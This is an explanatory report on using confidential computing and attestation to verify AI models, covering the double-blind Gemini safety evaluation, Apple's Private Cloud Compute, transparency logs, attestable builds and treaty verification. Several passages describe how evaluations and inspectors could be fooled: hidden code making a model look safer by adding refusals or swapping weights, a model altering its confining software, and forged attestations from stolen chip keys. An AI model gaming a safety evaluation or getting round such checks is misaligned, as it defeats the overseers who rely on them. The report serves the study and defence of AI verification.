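| Google Cloud | The machine |
| AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit | The first evaluation |
| MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks | The prompts for the first evaluation |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | The second evaluation, with its own prompts |
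| OpenMined | PySyft, the software that ran the exchange |

### Why the questions had to stay secret

An evaluator that queries a model over the internet sends every question to the developer in readable form. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Double Blind Evals* that even if the developer promises not to keep the questions, they could accidentally end up in later training data and inflate the model's scores. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but the researchers know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's readable weights to protect a benchmark.

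They also mention a laboratory that tested 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and published the best score. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) identifies the laboratory as Meta. Keeping the questions secret wouldn't have prevented this, because a developer could also run 27 double-blind tests and publish the best result.

### How PySyft runs the exchange

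An ordinary enclave protects one customer from the company that owns the computer, but a double-blind test also has to protect two customers of the same computer from each other. Trask and colleagues start from a puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires could agree on a short public program that takes both balances, outputs only who has more, and deletes everything. Each would check the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running that program before sending in a balance.

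PySyft extends this to models and benchmarks. Its general procedure has seven steps:

1. The model owner gathers the weights and the inference code, which is the program that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the prompts and the evaluation code.
2. One side rents a machine with a confidential GPU and starts PySyft on it. This side can switch the machine off but should have no other special power over it.
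3. Each side requests an attestation and compares the measurements with the reference values.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock version of its model or benchmark. The other side downloads the mock and uses it to test its own code.
5. Each side uploads its real files and code over an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reads the other's code, parts of which may be hidden, and approves or rejects it.
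7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whoever the two sides chose beforehand.

The encrypted connection in step 5 relies on the same kind of link that CENSUS built by hand, so each side can tell that its files are going to the software it has just checked.

The mock versions serve the same purpose as the made-up copies in the 2024 pilot. If the interface is standard, the two sides can name it instead of using mock versions. The paper doesn't specify whether the Gemini evaluations used them.

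### How to approve code that is partly hidden

Both millionaires can read the whole program before agreeing to it. A model developer's inference code and an evaluator's grading code, however, may contain trade secrets. If AVERI approved a program it couldn't read, that program might copy the prompts and send them to Google.

Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out the sensitive parts if those parts call only functions on an agreed allow-list. They reason that any program can be broken down into operations too basic to be secret. For example, PyTorch, a public library for building AI models, has a function that adds two blocks of numbers. Everyone knows what it does, and it can't send anything over a network. The developer's secret is how it combines thousands of such operations.

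Suppose Google had an unusual way of combining two blocks of numbers and wanted to hide it. AVERI would see that passage of code blacked out, with confirmation that it used only addition and multiplication. If the passage also contained code to start a server or write to a file outside the enclave, the check would fail. OpenMined's tool *syft-restrict* runs this check inside the enclave when someone submits code, and the other side receives an attestation of the result. The evaluator can use the same method to hide its grading code from the developer.

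The allow-list would fail if it permitted even one function that writes data somewhere the host can read. Prompts could also leak through the test results if the model owner received them, because hidden code could disguise the prompts as part of the results using only arithmetic. This could not happen in AVERI's evaluation because only AVERI decrypted the model's answers.

The paper says the method gives both sides confidence in "privacy" (the data stays secret) and "veracity" (the promised program really runs). A ban on network functions helps mainly with privacy. Hidden code could stay within the allow-list and still make the model look safer than it is, for example by adding an instruction to refuse anything risky or by using different weights for certain prompts. AVERI would then draw wrong conclusions about Gemini, even though its questions stayed secret.

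### What happened with Gemini

The test ran on a confidential VM on Google Cloud, with an Intel processor running TDX and one Nvidia H100 in confidential mode. The VM ran Confidential Space, Google's system for running attested software. PySyft ran inside it, along with Nvidia's attestation software and Google's own software for running Gemini.

AVERI went first, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Its prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons that tests whether a model responds acceptably to hazardous requests. MLCommons holds some of the prompts in reserve, and no model had processed the ones AVERI used. AVERI's prompts covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm, hate speech, violent crime, and chemical and biological weapons.

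AVERI encrypted the prompts, and its staff decrypted and graded the answers, apparently outside the enclave. In the paper's general design, the enclave instead computes overall scores and releases only those. The attestation doesn't cover the staff's grades, so an outsider who wanted to rely on them would have to trust AVERI.

The Singapore institute then ran its own evaluation, using prompts meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. The paper covers this evaluation in only a few lines and doesn't describe how the institute graded the answers.

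Google applied the allow-list to only part of its code. The method assumes that the inference code uses only operations from public libraries, but Gemini's also uses Google's proprietary operations. Trask and colleagues judged that replacing these would take too much engineering work for the project. AVERI therefore had to accept some code that it couldn't read and the tool couldn't check. Trask and colleagues report that AVERI knew this and agreed to go ahead.

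This gap is serious because the unchecked code handled the prompts in readable form. The paper mentions that Google's model server used Unix domain sockets, which let programs on one machine exchange data without a network. That is a sensible choice, but it doesn't stop a program from also opening a network connection. The evaluators had to rely on the rest of the system to block outside connections, and on Google not to have written code that would get around the block.

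### What the pilot established

The main achievement was organisational. Google let two evaluators put unreleased prompts into a machine that also held a commercial model's real weights. A company's lawyers and security team could easily have blocked a project like this, but OpenMined credits Google's security, legal and engineering staff with taking the unfamiliar system seriously.

The pilot also showed that a recent commercial model can run in this set-up. Google trained the model on its own TPU chips, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card*. For the pilot, Google had to run the model on an Nvidia GPU, inside a confidential VM and alongside another organisation's software.

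The two sides took unequal risks, however. Google's weights stayed on its own cloud, so its main worry was that the evaluators' code might extract them. AVERI and the Singapore institute sent their prompts to a machine run by the company they were testing. A developer that rents its computers from another firm would put its weights at greater risk than Google did.

Google also chose a fairly low-stakes model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. MINT Research notes that Google had described it as the fastest and cheapest model in its family when it became generally available in July 2025. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) shows that a newer version existed by March 2026. The weights were still a trade secret, but the pilot doesn't show whether Google would do the same with its most capable model.

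### What the participants did not report

Gemini's results were not made public. The paper contains no scores, and MINT Research, drawing on an account by AVERI's Carly Tryens, reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential assessment with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures.

One reason may be that MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing results that aren't from an official AILuminate test. The paper doesn't give this explanation, and the rule couldn't account for the missing Singapore results, since the institute used its own prompts.

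The number of prompts is also missing. AILuminate has more than 24,000 per language, and the paper mentions only "a selection". The number would matter a great deal to anyone interpreting a result. If a model gives no unsafe answers to *n* randomly chosen prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level:

- With 50 prompts: 3 ÷ 50 = 6%
- With 5,000 prompts: 3 ÷ 5,000 = 0.06%

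A model that fails 6% of the time would produce many harmful answers in a popular service. The paper gives the version of the benchmark's standard that AVERI used as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but they take that figure from an article Nvidia published in 2023, long before this model existed. They report no speed measurements of their own. Slowdowns in other single-GPU tests varied so widely that Gemini's could have been well above or below 5%.

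They also argue that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. This is plausible, but their evidence is the 2024 pilot, and they don't report how long people spent on the Gemini evaluations. That figure would have been much more informative than the 27 minutes from 2024, because this time the reviewers had real secrets to protect.

The paper reports no attempt to attack the system, such as by getting a prompt past the allow-list, extracting part of the weights through the evaluation code, or making PySyft accept an attestation from the wrong machine. A successful run shows that the parts work together when everyone follows the procedure, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if one side cheated.

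Finally, as in the 2024 pilot, nothing proves that the tested weights are the ones in the model the public uses. Google supplied the weights, the evaluators couldn't inspect them, and users received no signed statement like the one Attestable Audits provides.

### Google's several roles

Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave can be trusted because the cloud company and the chip maker would have to conspire to break it. That argument works well if a developer and an evaluator rent a machine from a third company with no stake in the test. In this test, Google owned the model, operated the cloud and supplied the operating system, and its services signed and verified the attestation report.

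The paper's own description of a sound design shows how much this changed:

| The design | The Gemini pilot |
|---|---|
| Each side reads the other's code or confirms that hidden parts use only permitted functions | Some of Google's code was neither readable nor checked |
| Anyone can rebuild the software and get the same hash | Outsiders can't rebuild Google's operating system exactly, because each build uses Google's private signing keys |
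| Each side verifies the attestation without relying on a central service | The participants relied on Google's services |
| The side that starts the machine can only switch it off | Google also ran the cloud and the verification service |

If AVERI relied on a statement signed by Google's own service, Google could have read AVERI's prompts by starting a VM with altered software and having the service sign a statement that the software was the approved version. Google wouldn't have needed Intel's help, because AVERI would have been trusting Google's signature instead of Intel's. Google could also have hidden something in the inference code that AVERI couldn't inspect. There is no evidence that Google did either, but the attestation can't rule them out.

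Some safeguards against deception by Google remained. Google publishes the operating system's source code and reference values, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. Deception would also have required people in several parts of the company to cooperate and keep it secret, and Google would have risked its reputation for a set of test questions.

The pilot offers good protection against prompts being logged and later used as training data, which is the danger the paper emphasises, because the people and systems that normally handle requests to Gemini never received readable prompts. It offers less protection against Google as a company deliberately deceiving the evaluator, because AVERI still had to trust much of what Google said. Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which is true only if Google's software and services behaved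 as promised.

The participants also had ties to one another. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. One of them, lead author Andrew Trask, also lists OpenMined, whose software was supposed to stand between the two sides. MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* describes the organization's president, Peter Mattson, as a senior staff engineer at Google. AVERI helped write the benchmark's hazard definitions as a member of an MLCommons working group. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists AI developers such as Amazon and Anthropic as members of the same group. According to the paper, MLCommons did not share the prompts broadly with the group.

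MINT Research quotes AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, as saying that AVERI received no payment for the evaluation. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind. Connections like these are common in a small field and don't suggest that anyone acted improperly, but the long list of participants makes the evaluation look more independent of Google than it was.

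### The researchers' plans

Trask and colleagues acknowledge all three technical weaknesses: the uninspected proprietary code, the builds that outsiders can't reproduce, and the reliance on Google's verification services. They plan to return to these problems in future work but give no dates. The reliance on Google's services looks easiest to reduce with existing tools. An evaluator could check the signatures from Intel and Nvidia directly, much as CENSUS advised, or the two sides could use a cloud that neither owns. The proprietary code is harder to deal with, because Google would have to rewrite part of its software or let somebody inspect it.

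Their next goal is to run larger models across many GPUs, using software that also hides the model's architecture from the evaluator. Eventually, they want attestation to be as simple as the padlock in a web browser, which participants in the 2024 pilot also asked for.

They also speculate that enclaves could help in testing highly capable models for skills such as hacking. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its weights or the software confining it, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. The measurements they describe don't seem to support this, because the hardware takes them as the software loads, so a later change in memory wouldn't alter them.

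Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind testing to be most useful for cybersecurity and for government bodies, where the test questions may themselves be dangerous or classified. According to MINT Research's summary, Tryens also sees a use in ordinary regulation. Laws on AI audits require auditors to protect confidential information but give little detail on how, and Tryens wants policymakers to use methods like this one to require deeper access. One such law, in Illinois, will require large frontier developers to commission independent compliance audits from 2028. Developers will have to publish a summary of each audit, whereas AVERI's findings on Gemini went only to Google.

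## How can outsiders check the software behind a hash?

A verifier learns very little from a genuine, fresh attestation that contains an unknown measurement. The measured program might enforce every rule in an agreement or none of them, and nobody can recover the code from its hash.

Outsiders who check a hash against a list of reference values still have to trust whoever decides what goes on the list. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) reduces the usual test to whether the attestation is valid and the measurement appears in an authorised log. A server with a valid attestation can therefore pass simply because the software's vendor added the measurement to the log.

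To get from a hash to what the program does, outsiders can use three remedies together:

- Published source code, or at least the finished software image, gives them something to examine.
- A reproducible build lets them compile the source themselves and confirm that they get the same hash.
- A transparency log gives everyone the same list of releases, so the vendor can't quietly use a different version for one customer or deny later that a version existed.

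### Why rebuilding software is hard

Reading the source code helps only if that code produced the running program. In 2020, attackers broke into a build server at SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, and added their own code to its updates. The source code didn't change, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) also describes the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a Linux compression package, in which the malicious file was in the release archive but not in the public code repository.

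A reproducible build would expose a tampered build server, because an outsider who compiled the same source would get a different hash. But the hashes of ordinary builds also differ for harmless reasons. For example, a compiler may record the time or the name of the folder it ran in. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. The share of its packages that outsiders couldn't reproduce fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release, and the remaining ones are probably the hardest to fix.

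Some builds also sign components, and outsiders can't produce the same file because they don't have the private key. Google's operating system had this problem in the Gemini pilot. Even a reproducible build protects people only if independent people keep rebuilding the software and comparing the results.

### How an iPhone checks a server

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It originally ran only on Apple's own chips, so it didn't use Nvidia attestation. It is still the most useful case here because ordinary people's phones automatically check its software against a public log.

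Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a request works:

1. The phone contacts the service through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address. It presents a single-use credential that doesn't name the user.
2. A load balancer, which spreads work across the servers, offers a small group that is likely to be free. It doesn't know who is asking, so it can't steer a particular person to a compromised server.
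3. The phone checks each server's certificate and attested measurements.
4. It checks that the measurements match a release in the public log.
5. It encrypts the request, then encrypts the key to that request separately for each server that passed.
6. One of those servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

A server running unlisted software never gets a usable key. Apple's staff could start such a server, but it would have no requests for them to read.

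The certificate in step 3 depends on people as well as cryptography. Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it and switching on a tamper sensor. Several Apple teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple also commissions an independent audit of its controls over the system that prepares the servers for use. A treaty body that copied this scheme would want its own inspectors present at that stage.

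Apple must log a release before any phone will use it, but it can publish the software image later. It promises to publish each image within 90 days of the log entry, or when the relevant software updates become available, if that is sooner. Users may therefore depend for up to 90 days on software that outsiders know only by its hash. If a release secretly copied users' data, researchers might not find out until after the data was taken. An inspector should ask for the image before the release is used.

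### What researchers found when they looked

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, describes how outsiders can download the software for each release, check the log's consistency, and run the server software on a Mac in a virtual research environment. There they can modify the software and test it with demonstration models. Apple pays up to $100,000 to anyone who gets a server to run unattested code, and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attacks.

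Apple has published the source code of only some components, including the code that creates and checks attestations, the program on the user's device that enforces the log check, the filter that limits what a server can write to its logs, and the research tools. The licence permits only limited use of this code, and outsiders can't reproduce the builds. For the rest of the system, they have to work from compiled programs, which are much harder to read than source code.

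Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, took apart the software on Apple's devices and altered the tokens that it sends to the servers. Each device holds a long-lasting token that shows it may use the service, and exchanges it for batches of one-time tokens. The devices did use the published protocol, but the servers were less strict than Apple's documents and code implied:

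| What Apple's material implies | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|
| The server checks that a one-time token came from the long-lasting token sent with it | It accepted a combination of tokens from two different devices |
| A one-time token works once | They could use the same one between two and five times |
| The server checks the signature on the long-lasting token | It accepted tokens with the signature blanked out |

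None of this let the researchers read anyone's data. The published source code contains the signature check, but apparently nobody had switched it on. A safety filter could also be in the source code but inactive, so an inspector would have to check the settings as well as the code.

On 7 July 2026, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, captured a new contents page for Apple's PCC Security Guide. According to ConductAtlas, the page lists properties that operators can configure while a server is running, and describes servers that check other servers' attestations on behalf of the user's device. A phone that sends a task to one server may then depend on that server to check the next one correctly.

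Dittmar and colleagues also wanted to know which model was answering. Between December 2025 and early March 2026 they repeated selected questions, got the same answers and concluded that Apple hadn't changed the model. When they gave the model five worked examples before each question, its score on the MMLU test was lower than the one Apple had published. They suspected differences in configuration, but said the model might also be slightly different. Comparing answers gives much weaker evidence than checking a hash of the model's weights, and could easily miss a small change.

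### How a log exposes a rewritten history

Whoever keeps an ordinary list can edit it, so a transparency log has to do more than publish one. The usual solution comes from Certificate Transparency, a system for recording websites' certificates that Google's *Transparent Logging* calls the original use of such logs. The log's keeper arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, the structure suggested earlier for checking parts of a dataset. The tree's final hash, the root, represents the whole list.

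A real log uses a hash function such as SHA-256. For a toy version, suppose the rule for combining two numbers *x* and *y* is to calculate 2*x* + 3*y* and keep the remainder after dividing by 101. The log has four releases, A, B, C and D, with the hashes 14, 27, 33 and 58:

- A and B: 2 × 14 + 3 × 27 = 109, which leaves 8
- C and D: 2 × 33 + 3 × 58 = 240, which leaves 38
- Root: 2 × 8 + 3 × 38 = 130, which leaves 29

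The keeper signs the root, 29, and publishes it.

Suppose a server reports release C. To prove that C is in the log, the keeper sends the phone D's hash, 58, and the combined value for A and B, 8. The phone combines C's hash, 33, with 58 to get 38, then combines 8 with 38 to get 29. This matches the signed root, so C is in the log. The phone didn't have to download the other releases. Even for a log with about a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes.

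Suppose an inspector visited earlier, when the log contained only A and B, and wrote down its root, 8. To prove that the log has only grown since then, the keeper supplies the combined value for C and D, 38. The inspector combines 8 with 38, gets the current root, 29, and knows that A and B are unchanged.

If the keeper had secretly replaced B with another release whose hash is 40, the numbers would come out differently:

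- A and the new B: 2 × 14 + 3 × 40 = 148, which leaves 47
- New root: 2 × 47 + 3 × 38 = 208, which leaves 6

The inspector's calculation still gives 29, but the published root is now 6, so someone has changed the history. With a rule this simple, the keeper could work out a false value for C and D that made the inspector's result match the new root, but SHA-256 would prevent that.

The keeper can also cheat by maintaining two logs, each consistent on its own, and showing one to the inspector and the other to users. Apple forbids this in its rules for the certificate logs that its devices accept. The inspector can detect it only by comparing roots with other people. In one common defence, independent witnesses check and countersign every new root, and users' devices reject any root without enough countersignatures.

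Even with an accurate log, phones would accept malicious software if Apple signed it and added it to the log. AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* explains that the log establishes that a program is on public record, and someone else has to decide whether to trust it. Logging does make cheating riskier, since it would leave permanent evidence for any researcher who examined the image. That risk is a good deterrent for a company whose customers can leave, but it would probably matter less to a government that expected to gain a decisive advantage before anyone finished the analysis.

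### Apple's move to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to other companies' hardware for the first time. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers in Google's data centres with Intel processors running TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA confirms that the GPUs are Blackwell models. PCC therefore now depends partly on the same kind of GPU evidence as the governance prototypes, on a far larger scale.

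Apple added several protections that go beyond an ordinary confidential VM:

- It treats the software outside the VM as part of the trusted computing base, from the firmware to the host's operating system, and promises to publish all the binaries. Google Cloud describes the host software as open source.
- It keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the PCC fleet.
- Any component that could leak users' data if compromised needs attestations that rest on at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors.
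- A separate confidential VM, which takes no outside input, holds the attested keys.

Apple still decides which software its devices accept, so Google can't approve a release by itself.

*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* notes that the move adds independent hardware roots of trust, but also adds companies and supply chains that users have to trust. If a valid report needs signatures from two vendors, a forger has to compromise both. But a single faulty component can leak a secret, and there are now more components. The change therefore helps an inspector who cares mainly about forged reports, but may not help a user who cares mainly about secrecy.

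The new protections weren't all in place at the start. Apple planned to phase them in during a summer preview, and according to InfoQ (2026) it kept its own servers running in parallel. Apple promised to update its Security Guide with a fuller technical account later in the year. The guide's July contents page doesn't list a chapter on Google Cloud.

### What Google and Meta offer

Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini on Google's TPU chips, so it produces no Nvidia attestation evidence. When it launched in 2025, users had to rely mainly on an outside review. Google wrote that an external auditor had validated the design, and promised to add more ways for others to verify it later. The auditor, NCC Group (2025), reviewed source code for the server that receives requests and how the system matches its software to a transparency log. An expert review can go deeper than a hash check, but it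 covers only the version the auditor saw, and Google can change the software afterward.

Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp is closer to Apple's design. sysdesign-wiki, which summarises companies' engineering posts, reports that Meta publishes its VM image and records the approved hashes in a log that a third party keeps. The user's app checks the log before it releases the session keys. Third-party control makes it harder for Meta to rewrite the log, though Meta still chooses what to put in it. The WhatsApp audit found ways to change the program's behaviour without changing its hash, which no log of hashes can reveal.

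### Building secret code inside an enclave

Apple, Google and Meta can publish as much code as they like. An AI developer may refuse to publish its inference code at all, and outsiders can't rebuild a program without the source. Hugenroth and colleagues propose attestable builds for this case. Instead of repeating the build, the verifier checks a signed report about how it happened:

1. A TEE starts from a public image that contains the build system.
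2. The build system downloads the source code and records its hash, including the hash of the build instructions.
3. It compiles the code inside a sandbox within the TEE.
4. The hardware signs a report that links the image, the source hash and the finished program.
5. The developer publishes the report in a transparency log.

The sandbox is necessary because source code can contain instructions that run during the build. Without the sandbox, malicious instructions could take over the build system and make it record a false hash. The hardware would not detect this because it measures the TEE only at startup.

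A build report allows one person to review the source code and another to check the server. Suppose an inspector reads a developer's filter code in a secure room, approves it and writes down its hash. The build report links that hash to the hash of the finished program, 9c41. When a server later reports 9c41, a verifier who has never seen the code can tell that the server loaded the version the inspector approved.

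Hugenroth and colleagues tested a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It added 42 seconds to the start of each build and made the build itself about 14% slower, or up to 68% slower with a stricter sandbox. The prototype compiled the Linux kernel, and it compiled Clang, a large and complicated compiler, without changes to Clang's source code or build scripts. A developer could adopt this approach in far less time than Debian needed for reproducible builds.

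An attestable build adds another dependence on a chip maker, whereas a verifier can check a reproducible build on any computer. Someone who can forge the report from the TEE that ran the build can attach the hash of harmless source code to a malicious program, and the server's own attestation will not reveal the substitution.

Combining the two methods reduces that risk, using several vendors' TEEs as Schnabl and colleagues suggested for audits. The developer runs a reproducible build in each TEE, and the verifier checks that all of them produced the same file. The result is reliable if at least one TEE is trustworthy, even if the verifier doesn't know which one. However, the build must again be reproducible, and every TEE must have access to the secret source code.

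### Could rival states use the same system?

Apple's scheme, like conditional key release, works only because someone can withhold what the server needs, in this case the user's data. A treaty verifier has nothing comparable to withhold from a state that already owns the chips and the model's weights. That state can run unlisted software, then start an approved image when the verifier asks for a report. The log would correctly list the approved image but would not show the unlisted software.

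A treaty could declare a missing or unlisted report a violation, but this would replace the phone's automatic refusal with a political response. Governments would have to argue about whether a server had broken down or its owner was hiding something, which might take months.

Apple's users also accept a concentration of power that a rival state wouldn't. For its original servers, Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys, runs the machines, and writes both the server software and the phone software that checks the servers. Trail of Bits, in *PCC* (2024), warned that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. The Google Cloud version spreads this power among Apple, Google, Intel and Nvidia, but all four are American companies. Gloria Z argues that a treaty probably couldn't rely only on hardware vendors in one country.

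The log is the easiest part to share. It contains little more than hashes, so each government could hold a complete copy, and a treaty body could hold another. A verifier would accept a new root only with enough countersignatures. If the rule required every government to sign, a hostile one could block its rival's software updates, including urgent security fixes. If it required two signatures out of three, with the treaty body as the third party, neither government alone could block an update, rewrite the log, or show its rival a false copy.

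The treaty body could also refuse to add a release to the log until its inspectors had read the code and checked the build. Inspectors could then catch bad releases before they were logged, but this still wouldn't prevent a state from running software that it never submitted.

Much of what each side wants to protect could stay secret. The public needs only the hashes, while inspectors need the source code, the build report and all the settings that affect the rule. Gloria Z suggests the weights and users' data could stay private if inspectors can treat them as numbers the program operates on. That is reasonable for checking that every request passes through a filter, since the filter's place in the code doesn't depend on the weights. But she doubts anyone can judge complicated inference software from an incomplete view of it. For example, a state that hides the model's architecture may also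 have to hide the code that loads the model, and inspectors need that code to confirm that the program uses the same weights it hashed.

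## Would the proof hold if the chip owner were hostile?

Remote attestation works only if the chip's owner can't get at the secret keys inside the machine. A cloud company has little reason to try, but a government that intends to break a treaty it has signed has a strong reason and physical access to the machines.

### Who confidential computing was built to stop

In a security review of Intel TDX 1.5, Google describes TDX as mainly a defence against a malicious or compromised host. The potential attackers include the hypervisor, the host's operating system, its start-up firmware and other virtual machines, all of which are software. Gloria Z adds rogue data-centre employees with physical access to the hardware, but notes that locked cages and security cameras normally deter them. The cloud company pays for that security, so under a treaty the people providing it would work for the party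 suspected of violating the agreement.

Gloria Z describes the treaty adversary as a state that wants to train models secretly, may have had the hardware before inspections began, and may have large intelligence services and influence over chip makers.

| | Dishonest cloud operator | State evading a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Read a customer's data | Give an inspector a false report about its own machines |
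| Means | Mostly software | Software, laboratories and intelligence services |
| Time alone with the chip | Limited by colleagues, cameras and audits | Years |
| Influence over the chip maker | Little | Possibly a lot, if the maker is in its territory |

A state faking compliance has an easier task in one respect than an operator stealing a customer's data. The operator has to break into a VM that somebody else controls, while the state controls both the host and the VM and only needs a way to get a false measurement signed.

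An operator can also be forced to become hostile. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists access compelled by law enforcement or a government as one way an attacker might reach a server. A cloud company that both sides trusted when they signed an agreement might later receive such an order.

The chip makers' own documents are hard to reconcile on physical attacks. Kodalapura, writing for Intel, lists protection against simple ones among TDX's objectives. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says Nvidia's protection covers "basic" physical attacks but not "sophisticated" ones. One of Nvidia's stated goals is to stop anyone from reading data by tapping the machine's internal connections. Nvidia encrypts data passing between the CPU and GPU but leaves the CPU's own memory to Intel and AMD, so part of that goal depended on two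 companies that had excluded such attacks from their own promises.

### The finding of October 2025

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to the servers and less than $1,000 of equipment, they obtained attestation keys from Intel CPUs. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) emphasise that these machines were fully updated and had the status "UpToDate", which means a verifier should trust them. With a key, the researchers could sign a report for any software, whether or not a TEE was running it. They then ran GPU work without any protection and still passed Nvidia's check.

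Earlier work had put the cost of the necessary equipment at around $170,000. The lower price matters even though a state could easily pay either, because if hobbyists can carry out the attack with second-hand equipment, a national laboratory can presumably do it more reliably and against harder targets. The attack also requires control of the host's operating system, which a chip owner already has.

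The researchers tested their forged reports on their own copies of several real systems to avoid harming anyone. One of these systems was dstack, the software that Cove's demonstration depended on. They defeated two applications built on dstack, including a chat interface for a language model. They did not test Cove, but its evidence comes from the same kind of Intel CPU through the same software.

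On AMD's newest processors, the researchers extracted only signing keys that belonged to a program inside a confidential VM, not the chip's own attestation key. This could still defeat a governance scheme like Duddu and He's, in which a key inside the VM signs the results. Anyone who stole that key could sign false results until the verifier demanded a new key.

### Why a leaked CPU key undermines the combined report

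All the evidence about the program and the model comes from the CPU's side, which is why the researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, call confidential VMs the "trust anchor" for Nvidia's system. The attack didn't require a key from an Nvidia GPU, and the researchers didn't extract one.

Suppose an inspector sends the nonce 7319 to a data centre that has promised to run only an approved model behind a safety filter. The owner has a stolen CPU key and is actually running a banned model on unprotected GPUs:

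1. The owner passes the nonce to a genuine GPU in confidential mode somewhere else. It returns a valid report.
2. The owner writes a CPU report that contains the approved VM's measurement, the approved model's hash, the nonce and a hash of the GPU's report, and signs it with the stolen key.
3. The inspector checks both certificate chains, both signatures, the nonce and every reference value. Everything matches.

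This is the two-server trick again, and the defence against it relied on a CPU measurement that the owner can now forge. According to Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, the researchers "borrowed" their GPU report and didn't own a GPU.

The researchers could also use their one stolen key to sign reports on any CPU, including one from another manufacturer. A state with 1,000 servers might therefore need to open only one. But if the inspector checked that each report came from a different registered processor, the state would have to extract a key from every processor whose reports it wanted to fake.

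*πCreds* (2026), which proposes a system built on TEEs, accepts that extracting a key in this way is practical and "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". PAL\*M's security proof excludes physical attacks, so this finding doesn't contradict it, but the proof gives no assurance against an owner who can carry one out.

### How the chip makers responded

Intel and AMD both replied that their products don't promise protection against the attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change the company's earlier position on physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because the attack is out of scope.

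Their position follows from a commercial choice. Early versions of Intel's SGX could use a strong form of encryption because they protected at most 256 megabytes of memory. Server chips have to protect terabytes, and Intel told Goodin that fuller protection would significantly raise the total cost of owning a server. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the industry as a whole accepted weaker resistance to physical attacks in return for very low overhead. To compensate, commercial products rely on the cloud company to guard the building. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, no software update can change the memory encryption in existing processors.

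This trade-off is defensible for a hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company. Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against. The companies' marketing had encouraged that belief. Goodin found that Nvidia claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers" and that Anthropic described enclaves as including protection against physical attacks.

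Nvidia told Goodin that it knew of the research and that physical security, together with controls such as Intel TDX, reduced the risk to GPUs. This was not very reassuring, because the researchers had broken TDX. Nvidia promised more details once the research was published, but doesn't appear to have released any by December 2026.

### Did newer hardware close the gap?

Intel's October 2025 notice listed Xeon 6, its current generation of server processor, among the affected platforms. In September 2026, De Meulemeester and colleagues announced a different physical attack, which uses a device that takes minutes to install and whose parts cost $159. On Intel TDX, the attack let them forge the measurement in an attestation report, so that a VM with a backdoor passed as a trusted one. They informed Intel and AMD before announcing it.

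TDX has two modes for protecting the integrity of memory, which Intel (2026) calls logical and cryptographic. The cryptographic mode is stronger, and De Meulemeester and colleagues found that it would prevent an attacker from tampering with other customers' VMs. But it would not prevent an attacker from forging the measurement of their own VM, so it does not help the inspector, whose suspect owns the VM.

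Another attack published that month needed no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor could read and change the memory of confidential VMs on AMD processors and forge valid attestation reports. Confidential computing is supposed to protect against this kind of attack, but not against the two physical ones. A hostile owner can look for both kinds of flaw and needs only one that works.

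SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports a further weakness, studied by a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker could let a client check a genuine server and then divert the connection, which is supposed to end inside the attested machine, to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include WhatsApp's Private Processing. CENSUS relied on a tie of this general kind to join its CPU and GPU evidence, so an inspector would want to know whether it was one of the seven.

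Daniel Genkin, who worked on TEE.fail, told Goodin that users can't tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement".

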